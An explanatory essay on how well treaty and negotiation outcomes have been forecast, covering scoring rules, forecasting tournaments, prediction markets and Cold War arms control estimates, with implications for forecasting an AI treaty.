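# How accurately treaties and negotiations have been forecast, and what that implies for forecasts of an AI treaty

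## How forecasts of negotiations are stated and scored

Governments negotiate treaties, ceasefires and less formal political understandings. Intelligence analysts forecast the outcomes for their own governments, and scholars publish forecasts. On public websites, volunteers enter a probability for each outcome, and the site combines these into a crowd forecast, usually a median or weighted average. Traders in prediction markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Some of these forecasts concern agreements that may never be negotiated, such as a treaty between the United States and China on artificial intelligence. Whether a precise figure such as "20% by 2030" is informative depends on how the forecaster worded the question and whether a series of such figures can be checked against events.

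Predictions stated in words are mostly hard to check. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought an invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success but wrote that it had "a fair chance", which President Kennedy allegedly took to mean better odds (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. A forecaster whose prediction hasn't come true can also reply that the event is still on its way. Stating a probability removes the ambiguity, and setting a deadline rules out that reply.

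The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed public forecasting site run by the US research organisation RAND, put such a question to its users in March 2025. *Will Ukraine and Russia agree to a ceasefire before 1 October 2025?* (dante, 2025) specified an event, a deadline and resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding between yes and no. The United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or both governments had to confirm the ceasefire, and a temporary, local or partial one did not count. The starting probability was 27%. An earlier draft also required the ceasefire to hold for 30 days. The writer dropped this condition after users objected that ceasefires nearly always bring accusations of breach, and that nobody could say on which day such a truce had ended.

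Metaculus, another forecasting site, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand the same question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The site scores no one on a question that it declares ambiguous (nobody can establish what happened) or annuls (events overturned one of the question's assumptions). Loose criteria can also cost money. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket had put $7 million into a contract on whether Ukraine would accept President Trump's proposed mineral deal. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*, the contract resolved "yes" with no agreement in place, after a large holder of the tokens used to vote on disputed outcomes voted that way.

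### Which event counts as an agreement

"Agreement" can refer to at least five events, which can be years apart: the parties begin talks, they settle a text, they sign it, it enters into force, and it survives. Member states of the World Health Organization settled the text of a Pandemic Agreement in April 2025 and adopted it that May, but as of May 2026 no state could sign it because an annex was still under negotiation (Moon 2026, *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter*). A 2024 forecast that governments would "reach a pandemic treaty by 2026" was therefore right if "reach" meant adopting the text and wrong if it meant signing it.

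The steps do not always come in order, and some agreements skip one. In a letter reproduced by Lawfare, a site on national security law, the US State Department told Congress that the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers was "not a signed document". A question on whether Iran would sign a nuclear deal that year could have resolved "no" even though the deal was reached.

During 2025 forecasters of the Russia–Ukraine talks faced separate questions on several of these events. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2025, will the presidents of Russia and Ukraine meet in person?* (2025) required only a meeting. The final crowd forecast was 4%, and no meeting took place. Good Judgment Open's *When will Russia and Ukraine sign or announce an agreement...?* (2024) counted an agreement regardless of when it would take effect, whereas the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *When will a bilateral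 ceasefire or peace agreement...?* (2025) required it to have taken effect. RAND also asked how long a ceasefire would last if one took effect in 2025. This called for a conditional forecast, the probability of one event assuming that another has happened, and the question was void under its rules because no ceasefire took effect. Even with long rules, RAND had to add in May 2025 that a unilateral Russian truce at Easter, mirrored by Ukraine, would not have counted as bilateral. Polymarket counted a signed "framework" or "roadmap" as signing a peace deal. Because of such differences in rules, two sites can publish quite different probabilities of "a deal" even when their forecasters agree about the war.

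### Two scores

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes/no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Averaged over many questions, a perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. Mellers and colleagues still use that version for geopolitical tournaments, so published scores for the same forecasts can differ by a factor of two.

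The log score is −ln(P), where P is the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better, as with the Brier score, except on sites that drop the minus sign. The 90% forecast scores 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong. The two scores diverge for wrong forecasts made with near certainty. A wrong forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a wrong forecast of 99.9% gets 0.998, which is barely worse. Between the same two forecasts, the log score rises from 4.6 to 6.9, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, and it is infinite for a wrong forecast of 100%.

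Both scores are "proper": a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating an honest belief. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. A cruder rule, such as scoring people by the probability they gave to the right answer, doesn't make q = p the best forecast. On a die roll, for example, a person gets a better expected score by giving a six a 5% chance than by giving it 17%, which is about the true chance.

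Real figures from the Ukraine talks give a feel for the scale. On 31 March 2025 three sites were running RAND's question on when a ceasefire would take effect, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) published their crowd forecasts side by side. The outcome was "not before 2026". Treating that as a yes/no question gives these scores:

| Site | Forecasters | "Not before 2026" | Brier score | Log score |
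|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 77 | 61% | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Glimt (Swedish Defence Research Agency) | 1,608 | 56% | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Metaculus | 47 | 26% | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| Always 50% | – | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

By 8 May the Metaculus crowd had moved to 47%, which would have scored 0.28. Because the score depends on the day chosen, Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question. The table ranks three crowds on a single event, which is very weak evidence about which crowd is better.

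### Calibration, discrimination and the forecasts to beat

An average Brier score mixes two abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events a person calls 20% likely, about 20% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out the standard way to separate them. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and let f be the share of all events that happened, f_k the share that happened in group k, and q_k the probability stated for that group. Then

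average Brier score = f(1 − f) − average of (f_k − f)² + average of (q_k − f_k)².

The second term rewards discrimination and the third penalises poor calibration.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, or the reverse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest is less well calibrated but far more useful. The second forecast's Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099, but the gap is wider on the log score, at 0.032 against 0.056 (lower is better on both).

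The first of those two forecasters was using the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. It is the natural benchmark. In Brier's example it rained on three of ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on today's scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095. Negotiations don't have as long a record as the weather, and their base rate depends on which past cases are counted. The rate of ceasefires among all wars differs from the rate among wars in their fourth year with a mediator, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

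The other common benchmark is the no-change forecast, which is that the current situation will continue. For most questions about a negotiation, this means forecasting a 0% chance of an agreement by the deadline.

### Rare events

The no-change forecast is hard to beat when agreements are rare. Suppose 5% of questions resolve "yes". A forecaster who always says 0% gets an average Brier score of 0.050, while one who always says 5%, the true base rate, gets 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Knowing the base rate, rather than only that deals usually fail, improves the score by just 0.0025.

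Even a skilled forecaster scores only slightly better than one who gives every negotiation a 5% chance. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 of 100 negotiations a 20% chance and the other 80 a 1.25% chance, and both figures are exactly right. Separating two groups whose chances differ sixteenfold takes considerable skill, but it improves the expected score only from 0.0475 to 0.0419. If the outcomes are independent, the forecaster who always says 5% will still score better in about one in six sets of 100 negotiations. MacKay's formula for the spread of the difference between two forecasters implies that it takes roughly 370 negotiations for the expected gain to reach twice the standard deviation due to luck. Paleka and colleagues note that, in mixed sets of questions, perfect foresight on events with a 5% base rate improves a score by less than a modest gain from 0.25 to 0.15 on coin-flip questions.

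The Brier score can also rank the worse forecast of a rare event first. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true chance of 10%, for which a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than one of 25%, even though it rules out something that could happen. This is because the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, while the log score depends on relative ones, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains. The log score seems the better choice for treaties, although one overconfident "never" can outweigh everything else in a forecaster's record.

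### How little one outcome says

Suppose one forecaster gave a treaty a 10% chance and another gave it 30%, and the deadline passes without a treaty. The first had put 90% on that outcome and the second 70%, so the evidence favours the first by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29 to 1. A reader who trusted them equally should now trust the first only slightly more. It takes ten independent missed deadlines, with the same forecasts each time, for the ratio to pass 10 to 1. A single treaty favours the second forecaster by 3 to 1, which cancels more than four missed deadlines.

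Ten questions about one war, each with a different deadline, depend on the same few decisions by two governments, so they count as far fewer than ten independent questions.

Telling a better forecaster from a worse one can take hundreds of questions. MacKay calculates that, for events with probabilities near 50%, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities in a contest of 100 questions, and a 2% chance in a contest of 400. MacKay once won a football forecasting contest by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), by Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen, reports 10,000 simulated tournaments of ten questions each, in which lucky unskilled players finished ahead of skilled players who stated their honest beliefs.

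### Probabilities over several years

A long deadline adds up many short ones. The hazard rate, f, is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If f stays constant, the probability that the event happens within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A constant hazard rate of 5% a year means a 23% chance that the event happens within five years, 40% within ten and 72% within twenty-five. When the rate varies, the chance is one minus the product of the chances of nothing happening in each period. Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of being dismissed at this week's review and, after surviving it, a 5% chance at the end of the year. The total chance of dismissal is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%. Negotiations seem closer to this example than to a constant rate, because the chance of a deal is higher around summits and changes of government.

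The formula converts a long-range forecast into a yearly probability. For a forecaster in December 2026, "20% by 2030" implies about 7% a year if the deadline is the start of 2030, and about 5% if it is the end. With the later deadline, the forecast should fall to about 15% if 2027 passes without an agreement. A forecaster who stays at 20% has in effect raised the hazard rate for the remaining years, and should be able to explain why.

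Scoring such forecasts before their deadlines also introduces a bias. A question about whether an agreement will be reached by 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time before then, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. In 2028, the only resolved questions will be about agreements that were reached, so forecasters who gave those agreements high odds will look more accurate than they are.

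## What forecasting tournaments and polls of scholars show about diplomatic questions

The largest set of scored forecasts about world politics, big enough to separate skill from luck, comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted to improve on forecasters' poor record. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* describes an earlier long-term study in which people often struggled to beat simple statistical models, even in their own field. IARPA wrote the questions and scored five research groups on the same measure. Each group could recruit forecasters and combine their probabilities however it liked.

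### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the experiments the group ran during the tournament. For the first season, the group recruited 2,246 people with at least a bachelor's degree through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. About 1,600 stated probabilities, and the rest traded on a prediction market. The researchers randomly assigned those who stated probabilities to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25. Some also took a 45-minute training module. The more effective of its two versions taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch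 for overconfidence.

After the first season the group took the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put 60 of them into teams of twelve. In the second season they beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if their first-season scores had been luck. The table gives second-season Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used the 0-to-2 version of the score, so the figures are half of theirs.

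| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training alone lowered the score by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18% and both together by 28%. Superforecasters scored about half as much as untrained people working alone. Their advantage mixes skill with the effect of working alongside other good forecasters, because the researchers did not leave any of the top 2% on their own for comparison. People also chose which questions to answer, which makes the raw averages a little less comparable than they look. (The advantages of training and teamwork held up when the researchers standardised the scores within each question.)

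The time left before the deadline mattered about as much as skill. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so a first-week forecast typically looked about three months ahead. At that distance untrained people scored 0.230, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Superforecasters in the first week did about as well as untrained people in the last week. Some of the late improvement requires no insight. If two governments have not yet agreed to meet, nearly anyone can predict that they won't sign anything by Friday.

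In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes/no questions from all four years. The average Brier score was 0.153 for everyone and 0.093 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' median was 0.032, about what a person gets by putting 82% on the outcome that occurs. So they were confident and right on most questions, and a minority of surprises produced most of their error. A treaty that comes sooner than people expected would be such a surprise.

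### The claim about intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications. Later retellings turned this into the claim that superforecasters beat professionals with classified information by 30%. No published study has made that comparison. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that it has no data on whether any superforecaster did better than any individual analyst. They add that when the column appeared, fewer than 20% of the questions had closed in the study usually cited for the claim.

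That study, by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, compared two crowds on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. Analysts traded on the intelligence community's internal prediction market. The Good Judgment Project combined the forecasts of its ordinary volunteers and its superforecasters, giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the result towards 0% or 100%. The combined forecast was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) attributes part of the gap to the method of combining forecasts. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

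The analysts in the market were also unrepresentative of their profession. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that they were a small, self-selected group, probably people who liked making numerical forecasts and were good at it. They may also have forecast outside their specialities, so that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

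Mandel was replying to Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, which compared the market with the written reports that policymakers receive. Because the reports gave likelihoods in words, Stastny and Lehner had readers estimate the probabilities the analysts had in mind. Mandel noted that the average Brier score of these estimates ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader, and closely tracked the reader's score on their own forecasts. It is therefore hard to tell whether the scores reflect the accuracy of the reports or of the people reading them.

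The US intelligence community doesn't systematically check its estimates against events, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian government's intelligence memoranda, and Friedman and colleagues describe those forecasts as surprisingly well calibrated.

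### Counting the diplomatic questions

All these figures combine negotiations with elections, exchange rates and coups, and there seems to be no published score for negotiations alone. Friedman and colleagues sorted the questions into fifteen topics, but they used the topics to test whether precise probabilities were more useful on some subjects than others, and found little difference. IARPA (2017) released millions of the tournament's forecasts to the public, so a score for negotiations could be calculated.

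A rough base rate can be estimated from *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues), which lists the questions from the first three seasons with their opening and closing dates. Forty-two are yes/no questions, each with a deadline, about whether parties would start, resume or extend talks, or reach or approve an agreement. The list has no outcomes, but a question that closed well before its deadline had usually resolved "yes". For example, a question on whether Sudan and South Sudan would sign a border security agreement was due to close on 1 December 2012 but closed on 27 September, the date of the *Agreement between Sudan and South Sudan on Border Issues* (2012). Nine of the 42 closed well before their deadlines.

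| What the question asked about | Questions | Probably "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, resuming or extending talks | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Approving a measure in the EU or the World Trade Organization | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Reaching any other agreement | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| All | 42 | 9 | 21% |

The count omits questions about joining an organisation, such as Serbia's candidacy for the European Union. Adding four of those gives 10 out of 46, or 22%. It also omits a question on talks between North and South Korea that closed three months early, in May 2013, apparently because the season had ended. It would treat a question that resolved "yes" on its last day as a "no".

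The overall 21% combines two very different kinds of question. The four approvals were the expansion of the eurozone's bailout fund, Ireland's referendum on the European Fiscal Compact, the EU's banking union and Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. In each case an institution had a procedure for approval. Outside such institutions, only two agreements were reached in time: the one between the Sudans, and Iran's acceptance in November 2013 of limits on uranium enrichment. The 19 that were not reached in time included a ceasefire in Syria, a nationwide ceasefire in Myanmar, a deal to keep US troops in Iraq and the Trans-Pacific trade pact. A treaty between rival powers seems more like these negotiations than like Ireland's referendum.

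Two out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 30% even if the questions were independent, and they weren't. Five of the 42 concerned Iran's nuclear programme. Another three asked whether the Six-Party talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons would resume, and all three resolved "no".

Forecasting 0% for each of the 21 questions would have earned an average Brier score of 0.095, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.093 across the whole tournament. The superforecasters may have done much better than 0.095 on these 21 questions, but a good average in a general tournament doesn't show that they, or anyone else, can beat a forecast of no change on treaties.

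The 42 questions on the list also cover only short horizons, of eleven months at most. Among the nine that probably resolved "yes", the wait ranged from two days for the Sudans to 226 days for the start of talks between Colombia's government and the FARC rebels, with a median of 56. IARPA often asked about a deal when it was already in sight. A later question was whether Colombia and the FARC would sign a formal peace agreement before May 2014. They did not sign one until 2016. A forecaster who gave that question 1% earned an excellent score without judging whether the war would end.

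The tournament's scoring may also have distorted forecasts of whether a deal would be reached by a given date. It averaged each person's daily scores over the days a question was open, and a question closed as soon as the event happened. Suppose a question runs for 100 days, and two governments have a 20% chance of signing at a summit on day 10 and otherwise won't sign at all. The first ten days make up the whole score if they sign, but only a tenth of it if they don't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% therefore gets the best expected score by stating 71% before the summit. According to technicalities and colleagues, this incentive could have affected the project's forecasters, though nobody knows how many of them noticed it.

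### What rounding costs

Intelligence reports generally express uncertainty in words, on the grounds that numbers would make the analysis look more rigorous than analysts intend. Friedman and colleagues tested how much accuracy this loses. They took the numerical forecasts from ACE, rounded each to the midpoint of its range on a verbal scale, and recalculated the Brier scores. A phrase such as "we assess" divides probabilities into two ranges, likely and unlikely. Low, moderate and high confidence divide them into three. The official US scale of 2015 has seven ranges of unequal width, from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

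| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranges | 22.1% | 141.7% |
| Three ranges | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Seven official ranges | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Rounding forecasts to the official scale loses less accuracy than rounding them to seven equal ranges, because the official scale has narrower ranges at the ends. "Remote" stops at 5%, whereas the lowest of seven equal ranges stops at 14%, so forecasts of 1% and 13% both become 7%. Many forecasts of agreements between rivals belong in that lowest range, where the effect of rounding depended on the forecaster's skill. Rounding superforecasters' lowest probabilities to 7% made their median score 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding barely changed the median Brier score and improved the median log score by 7.5%. Ordinary forecasters were evidently overconfident at the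 extremes, so a 1% forecast from one of them probably shouldn't be treated as very different from 7%.

Even superforecasters, the most accurate forecasters, could on average distinguish only about eleven ranges of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. A difference between 20% and 40% on a treaty can therefore be meaningful, but one between 20% and 22% almost certainly is not. Practice, training and teamwork predicted who could make fine distinctions better than education and numeracy, which predicted little. These findings come from forecasts made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and the value of precision at five or ten years is unknown.

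### Polls of international relations scholars

The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary surveys international relations scholars, including about current crises. From the evening of 24 February to the end of 27 February 2014, it asked, "Will Russian military forces intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine?" Of 905 scholars, 14% said yes. Russian forces controlled Sevastopol's airport on 28 February.

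Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, published a breakdown of the answers. Specialists in international security or in Russia and Eastern Europe were somewhat more likely to foresee the intervention. Scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions and self-described Liberals, who stress international law and institutions, were the least likely. Only these last two effects held in every version of the statistical analysis. Among 150 Liberals and Constructivists (who stress norms and identity) who did not study international law or organisations, 7% expected the intervention.

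The scholars could answer only yes, no or "don't know", so the 14% is not a probability. If all 905 had privately put the chance at 30%, a respectable forecast, the poll might have recorded no one saying yes. The question also had no deadline and did not specify what counted as intervening. Such answers can't be given a Brier score. One event also can't show whether a subgroup did better through insight or temperament, since people who expect an invasion in every crisis would have done best.

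TRIP has nonetheless asked many experts about events before they happened, which few other surveys do. It has also polled them on the nuclear negotiations with Iran. If it asked for percentages and set a date, a decade of its polls could be scored in the same way as ACE's forecasts.

### Prediction markets and AI systems

The evidence suggests that whether prediction markets beat polls depends on how the poll answers are combined. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as saying that, measured by Brier score, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20% and teams of superforecasters beat markets by 15% to 30%. The Goldstein comparison fits this pattern, since the analysts' market beat a plain average of volunteers' forecasts but lost to a weighted one. technicalities and colleagues conclude that well-combined polls generally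 do better than markets with little trading, such as most markets on obscure diplomatic questions.

Prediction markets may be somewhat more accurate when traders use real money. In studies that the same reviewers cite, real-money and play-money markets were about equally accurate on American football and soccer, but real-money markets did better on subjects outside sport. One comparison used 152 forecasts from the intelligence community's market, individual analysts and Intrade, a real-money market, on roughly matching topics up to four months ahead. Intrade's average Brier score was so low that a calibrated trader could have matched it only if typical prices were below 4% or above 96%. The reviewers suspect that the questions were easy or that luck played a part.

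Market prices for unlikely agreements that are years away will also tend to be too high, because traders earn little by correcting them. Suppose a contract pays $1 if two governments sign an AI treaty by the end of 2030, and in December 2026 it trades at 5 cents. A trader who is sure the treaty won't happen can buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and collect $1 four years later, a return of about 1.3% a year. Unless the site pays interest, a savings account may well do better, so the price can stay at 5 cents even if every informed trader thinks the chance is close to zero.

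AI forecasting systems are harder to test on past diplomacy than people are. A language model trained on recent text has probably read that Colombia and the FARC made peace and that the Six-Party talks never resumed, so its answers to the ACE questions would measure its memory. Paleka and colleagues warn that search tools can leak later information into tests meant to use only information from before a set date. A fair test uses questions that nobody can answer yet, which means waiting for their deadlines, and compares the system's forecasts with a forecast of no change.

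## Arms control at the end of the Cold War and other agreements that came quickly

A forecast of no change in US-Soviet arms control would have done badly in the late 1980s. When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, no major nuclear arms treaty between the two countries had entered into force since 1972. By the end of 1991 they had signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons. Together with their allies, they had also signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Each side had also promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty.

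US intelligence agencies recorded their expectations in national estimates, which are joint judgements for the president and senior officials. The government has since declassified many of them. The estimates give likelihoods in words, so nobody can score them exactly, but a reader can compare them with what happened.

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic and Political Objectives in Arms Control in 1985* (1985), finished about a week after Gorbachev took over, judged that his arrival would not suddenly transform Soviet policy. On intermediate-range missiles, it expected Moscow to ask for a halt to US deployments in Europe and for compensation for British and French nuclear forces. Its forecasts covered only 1985, and no treaty was signed that year. Gorbachev had signed one by the end of 1987, and it met neither demand.

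In a later CIA estimate, *Gorbachev's Policy Toward the United States, 1986-88* (22 September 1986), analysts thought that Soviet economic troubles would not force Gorbachev to make fundamental concessions within two years. They also expected him to put off another summit for as long as possible. Less than three weeks later he met President Reagan in Reykjavik, and within fifteen months of the estimate he had signed the INF Treaty. The treaty took major concessions that the three previous Soviet leaders had flatly rejected, according to Fischer in *At Cold War's End*, a CIA collection of declassified estimates. The analysts' forecast about economic pressure is still hard to call wrong, since Gorbachev may have made concessions that he didn't have to make.

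### The zero option

The INF Treaty grew out of an offer that hardly anyone expected Moscow to accept. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option": NATO, the Western alliance, would cancel the 572 intermediate-range missiles it planned to base in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet missiles already existed, while the American ones were two years from deployment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option*, arms control experts thought the proposal "unrealistic". In ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), a US diplomat remembers people seeing it as "impossible and ridiculous".

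In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner quotes Thomas Graham of the US arms control agency, who said the administration adopted the zero option because it believed the Soviets would never accept it, so that the deployments could go ahead. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that the proposal was "not negotiable". Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger at first worried that Moscow might accept, but came to agree that it would refuse. In 1983 *Time* wrote that there was "no way" Moscow would dismantle every missile in exchange for "paper" reductions.

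These judgements held for about five years, and the officials seem to have understood the Soviet government of 1981 well. But "never" was also a forecast about later governments, and the Soviet Union changed leaders three times in the next four years.

In a document from the period, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, US analysts guessed that Soviet military planners put the chance of arms control eliminating whole classes of weapons at "practically zero". The INF Treaty then eliminated one such class. If "practically zero" means 1%, the forecast has a log score of 4.6, where lower is better. A forecast of 10% would have scored 2.3.

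### Ten months in 1987

In early February 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet general staff, received a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He doubted that the arms talks in Geneva could make progress in Reagan's last two years. The Soviet government was then insisting on a package that tied INF missiles to long-range weapons and to limits on missile defence, above all on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The Americans, including Henry Kissinger, replied that the package made progress impossible and that the two sides should negotiate each subject separately. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarizes this meeting and the Soviet leadership's discussions.

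On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to untie the package, mostly for reasons that had little to do with missiles. He argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing and needed good news to offset the damage to its image in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day. The Americans had in effect correctly forecast that there would be no treaty while the package held. It was harder to forecast whether Gorbachev would give it up, and three weeks beforehand his most senior soldier apparently didn't expect him to.

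Even the negotiators misjudged how close they were to a treaty. On 14 April Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that he would include shorter-range missiles in the treaty and accept more inspection than Washington was prepared for. The Archive's editors call this meeting a real breakthrough. Two days later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty" and complained that Shultz was intent on extracting concessions. Shultz had not taken up Gorbachev's offer to eliminate both classes of missile worldwide, probably, the editors think, because he had no authority to pursue it. NATO adopted the same position in June. On 23 October, less than seven weeks before the signing, Shultz and Gorbachev met again but could not agree on a date for the summit. A forecaster following the talks closely would have had reason to lower the odds that week.

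The leaders signed on 8 December. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846.

### Conventional forces in Europe

The treaty on conventional forces followed more than 15 years of failed talks. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began negotiating troop cuts in central Europe in October 1973, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology*. They could not agree on how to divide the cuts, and the chronology adds that Washington saw no satisfactory way to verify troop numbers. The two sides gave up on 2 February 1989, at their 493rd plenary meeting, according to Borawski's *Conventional Arms Control in Europe, 1989*. New talks covering the whole continent began five weeks later. In November 1990, 22 months after the old talks ended, the members of both alliances signed a treaty limiting tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery,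 combat aircraft and helicopters.

A forecaster who predicted "no treaty this year" every year from 1974 would have been right sixteen times, then wrong in 1990. A standard rule for events that have not happened in n attempts gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next attempt, or 6% for 1990. By the start of that year, though, a forecaster could do far better by reading the news. The negotiators were arguing about the definition of a tank and the number of aircraft, and observers expected a treaty within months.

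Forecasts made two years ahead were much worse. The CIA's *Soviet Policy During the Next Phase of Arms Control in Europe* (1988), which used information up to 17 November 1988, two years and two days before the signing, said that an agreement acceptable to Moscow "could take years" and might not be possible at all. It did take years, and no outcome could have disproved the claim that it might not be possible. The paper's one clear forecast was that the Pact would not accept NATO's proposal for parity, which would have required the Pact to give up about 25,000 tanks and NATO 900. Moscow accepted equal ceilings six months later.

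In December 1988, about three weeks after the estimate, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 without asking for anything in return. The analysts had raised the possibility of unilateral withdrawals, especially from Hungary, but wrote that they had too little evidence to say whether or when an announcement might come. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told Congress that his office had never really studied whether the Soviet system could change politically. Fischer quotes him as adding that if they had predicted the cut a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". He also admitted that he would not have published a study forecasting political change, because people would have demanded that he be fired. If other analysts felt the same, the written estimates may have been more conservative than what they privately believed.

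Many in Washington discounted Gorbachev's announcement. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) called the cuts "encouraging but vague", and Brent Scowcroft, soon to be national security adviser, saw little military significance in them. The agencies revised their view within months. By April 1989, according to Fischer, they generally agreed that the United States could reach favourable agreements with Moscow over the next five to seven years, though they disagreed about whether the change would last. A year later, intelligence officials concluded that the withdrawals would virtually eliminate the Pact's ability to attack without reinforcements.

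Forecasts of when the treaty on conventional forces in Europe would be finished were better than forecasts of whether it was possible. In May 1989 President George Bush proposed finishing it in six months to a year, and contrasted this with Gorbachev's timetable of five to six years (Los Angeles Times, *President's Text*). Margaret Thatcher called Bush's target very optimistic in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1989), citing the daunting detail of definitions, counting rules and verification. The Heritage Foundation also thought the target might be optimistic, because the two sides had not agreed on how much equipment each of them had (*A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks*). The treaty was signed almost eighteen months after Bush's proposal.

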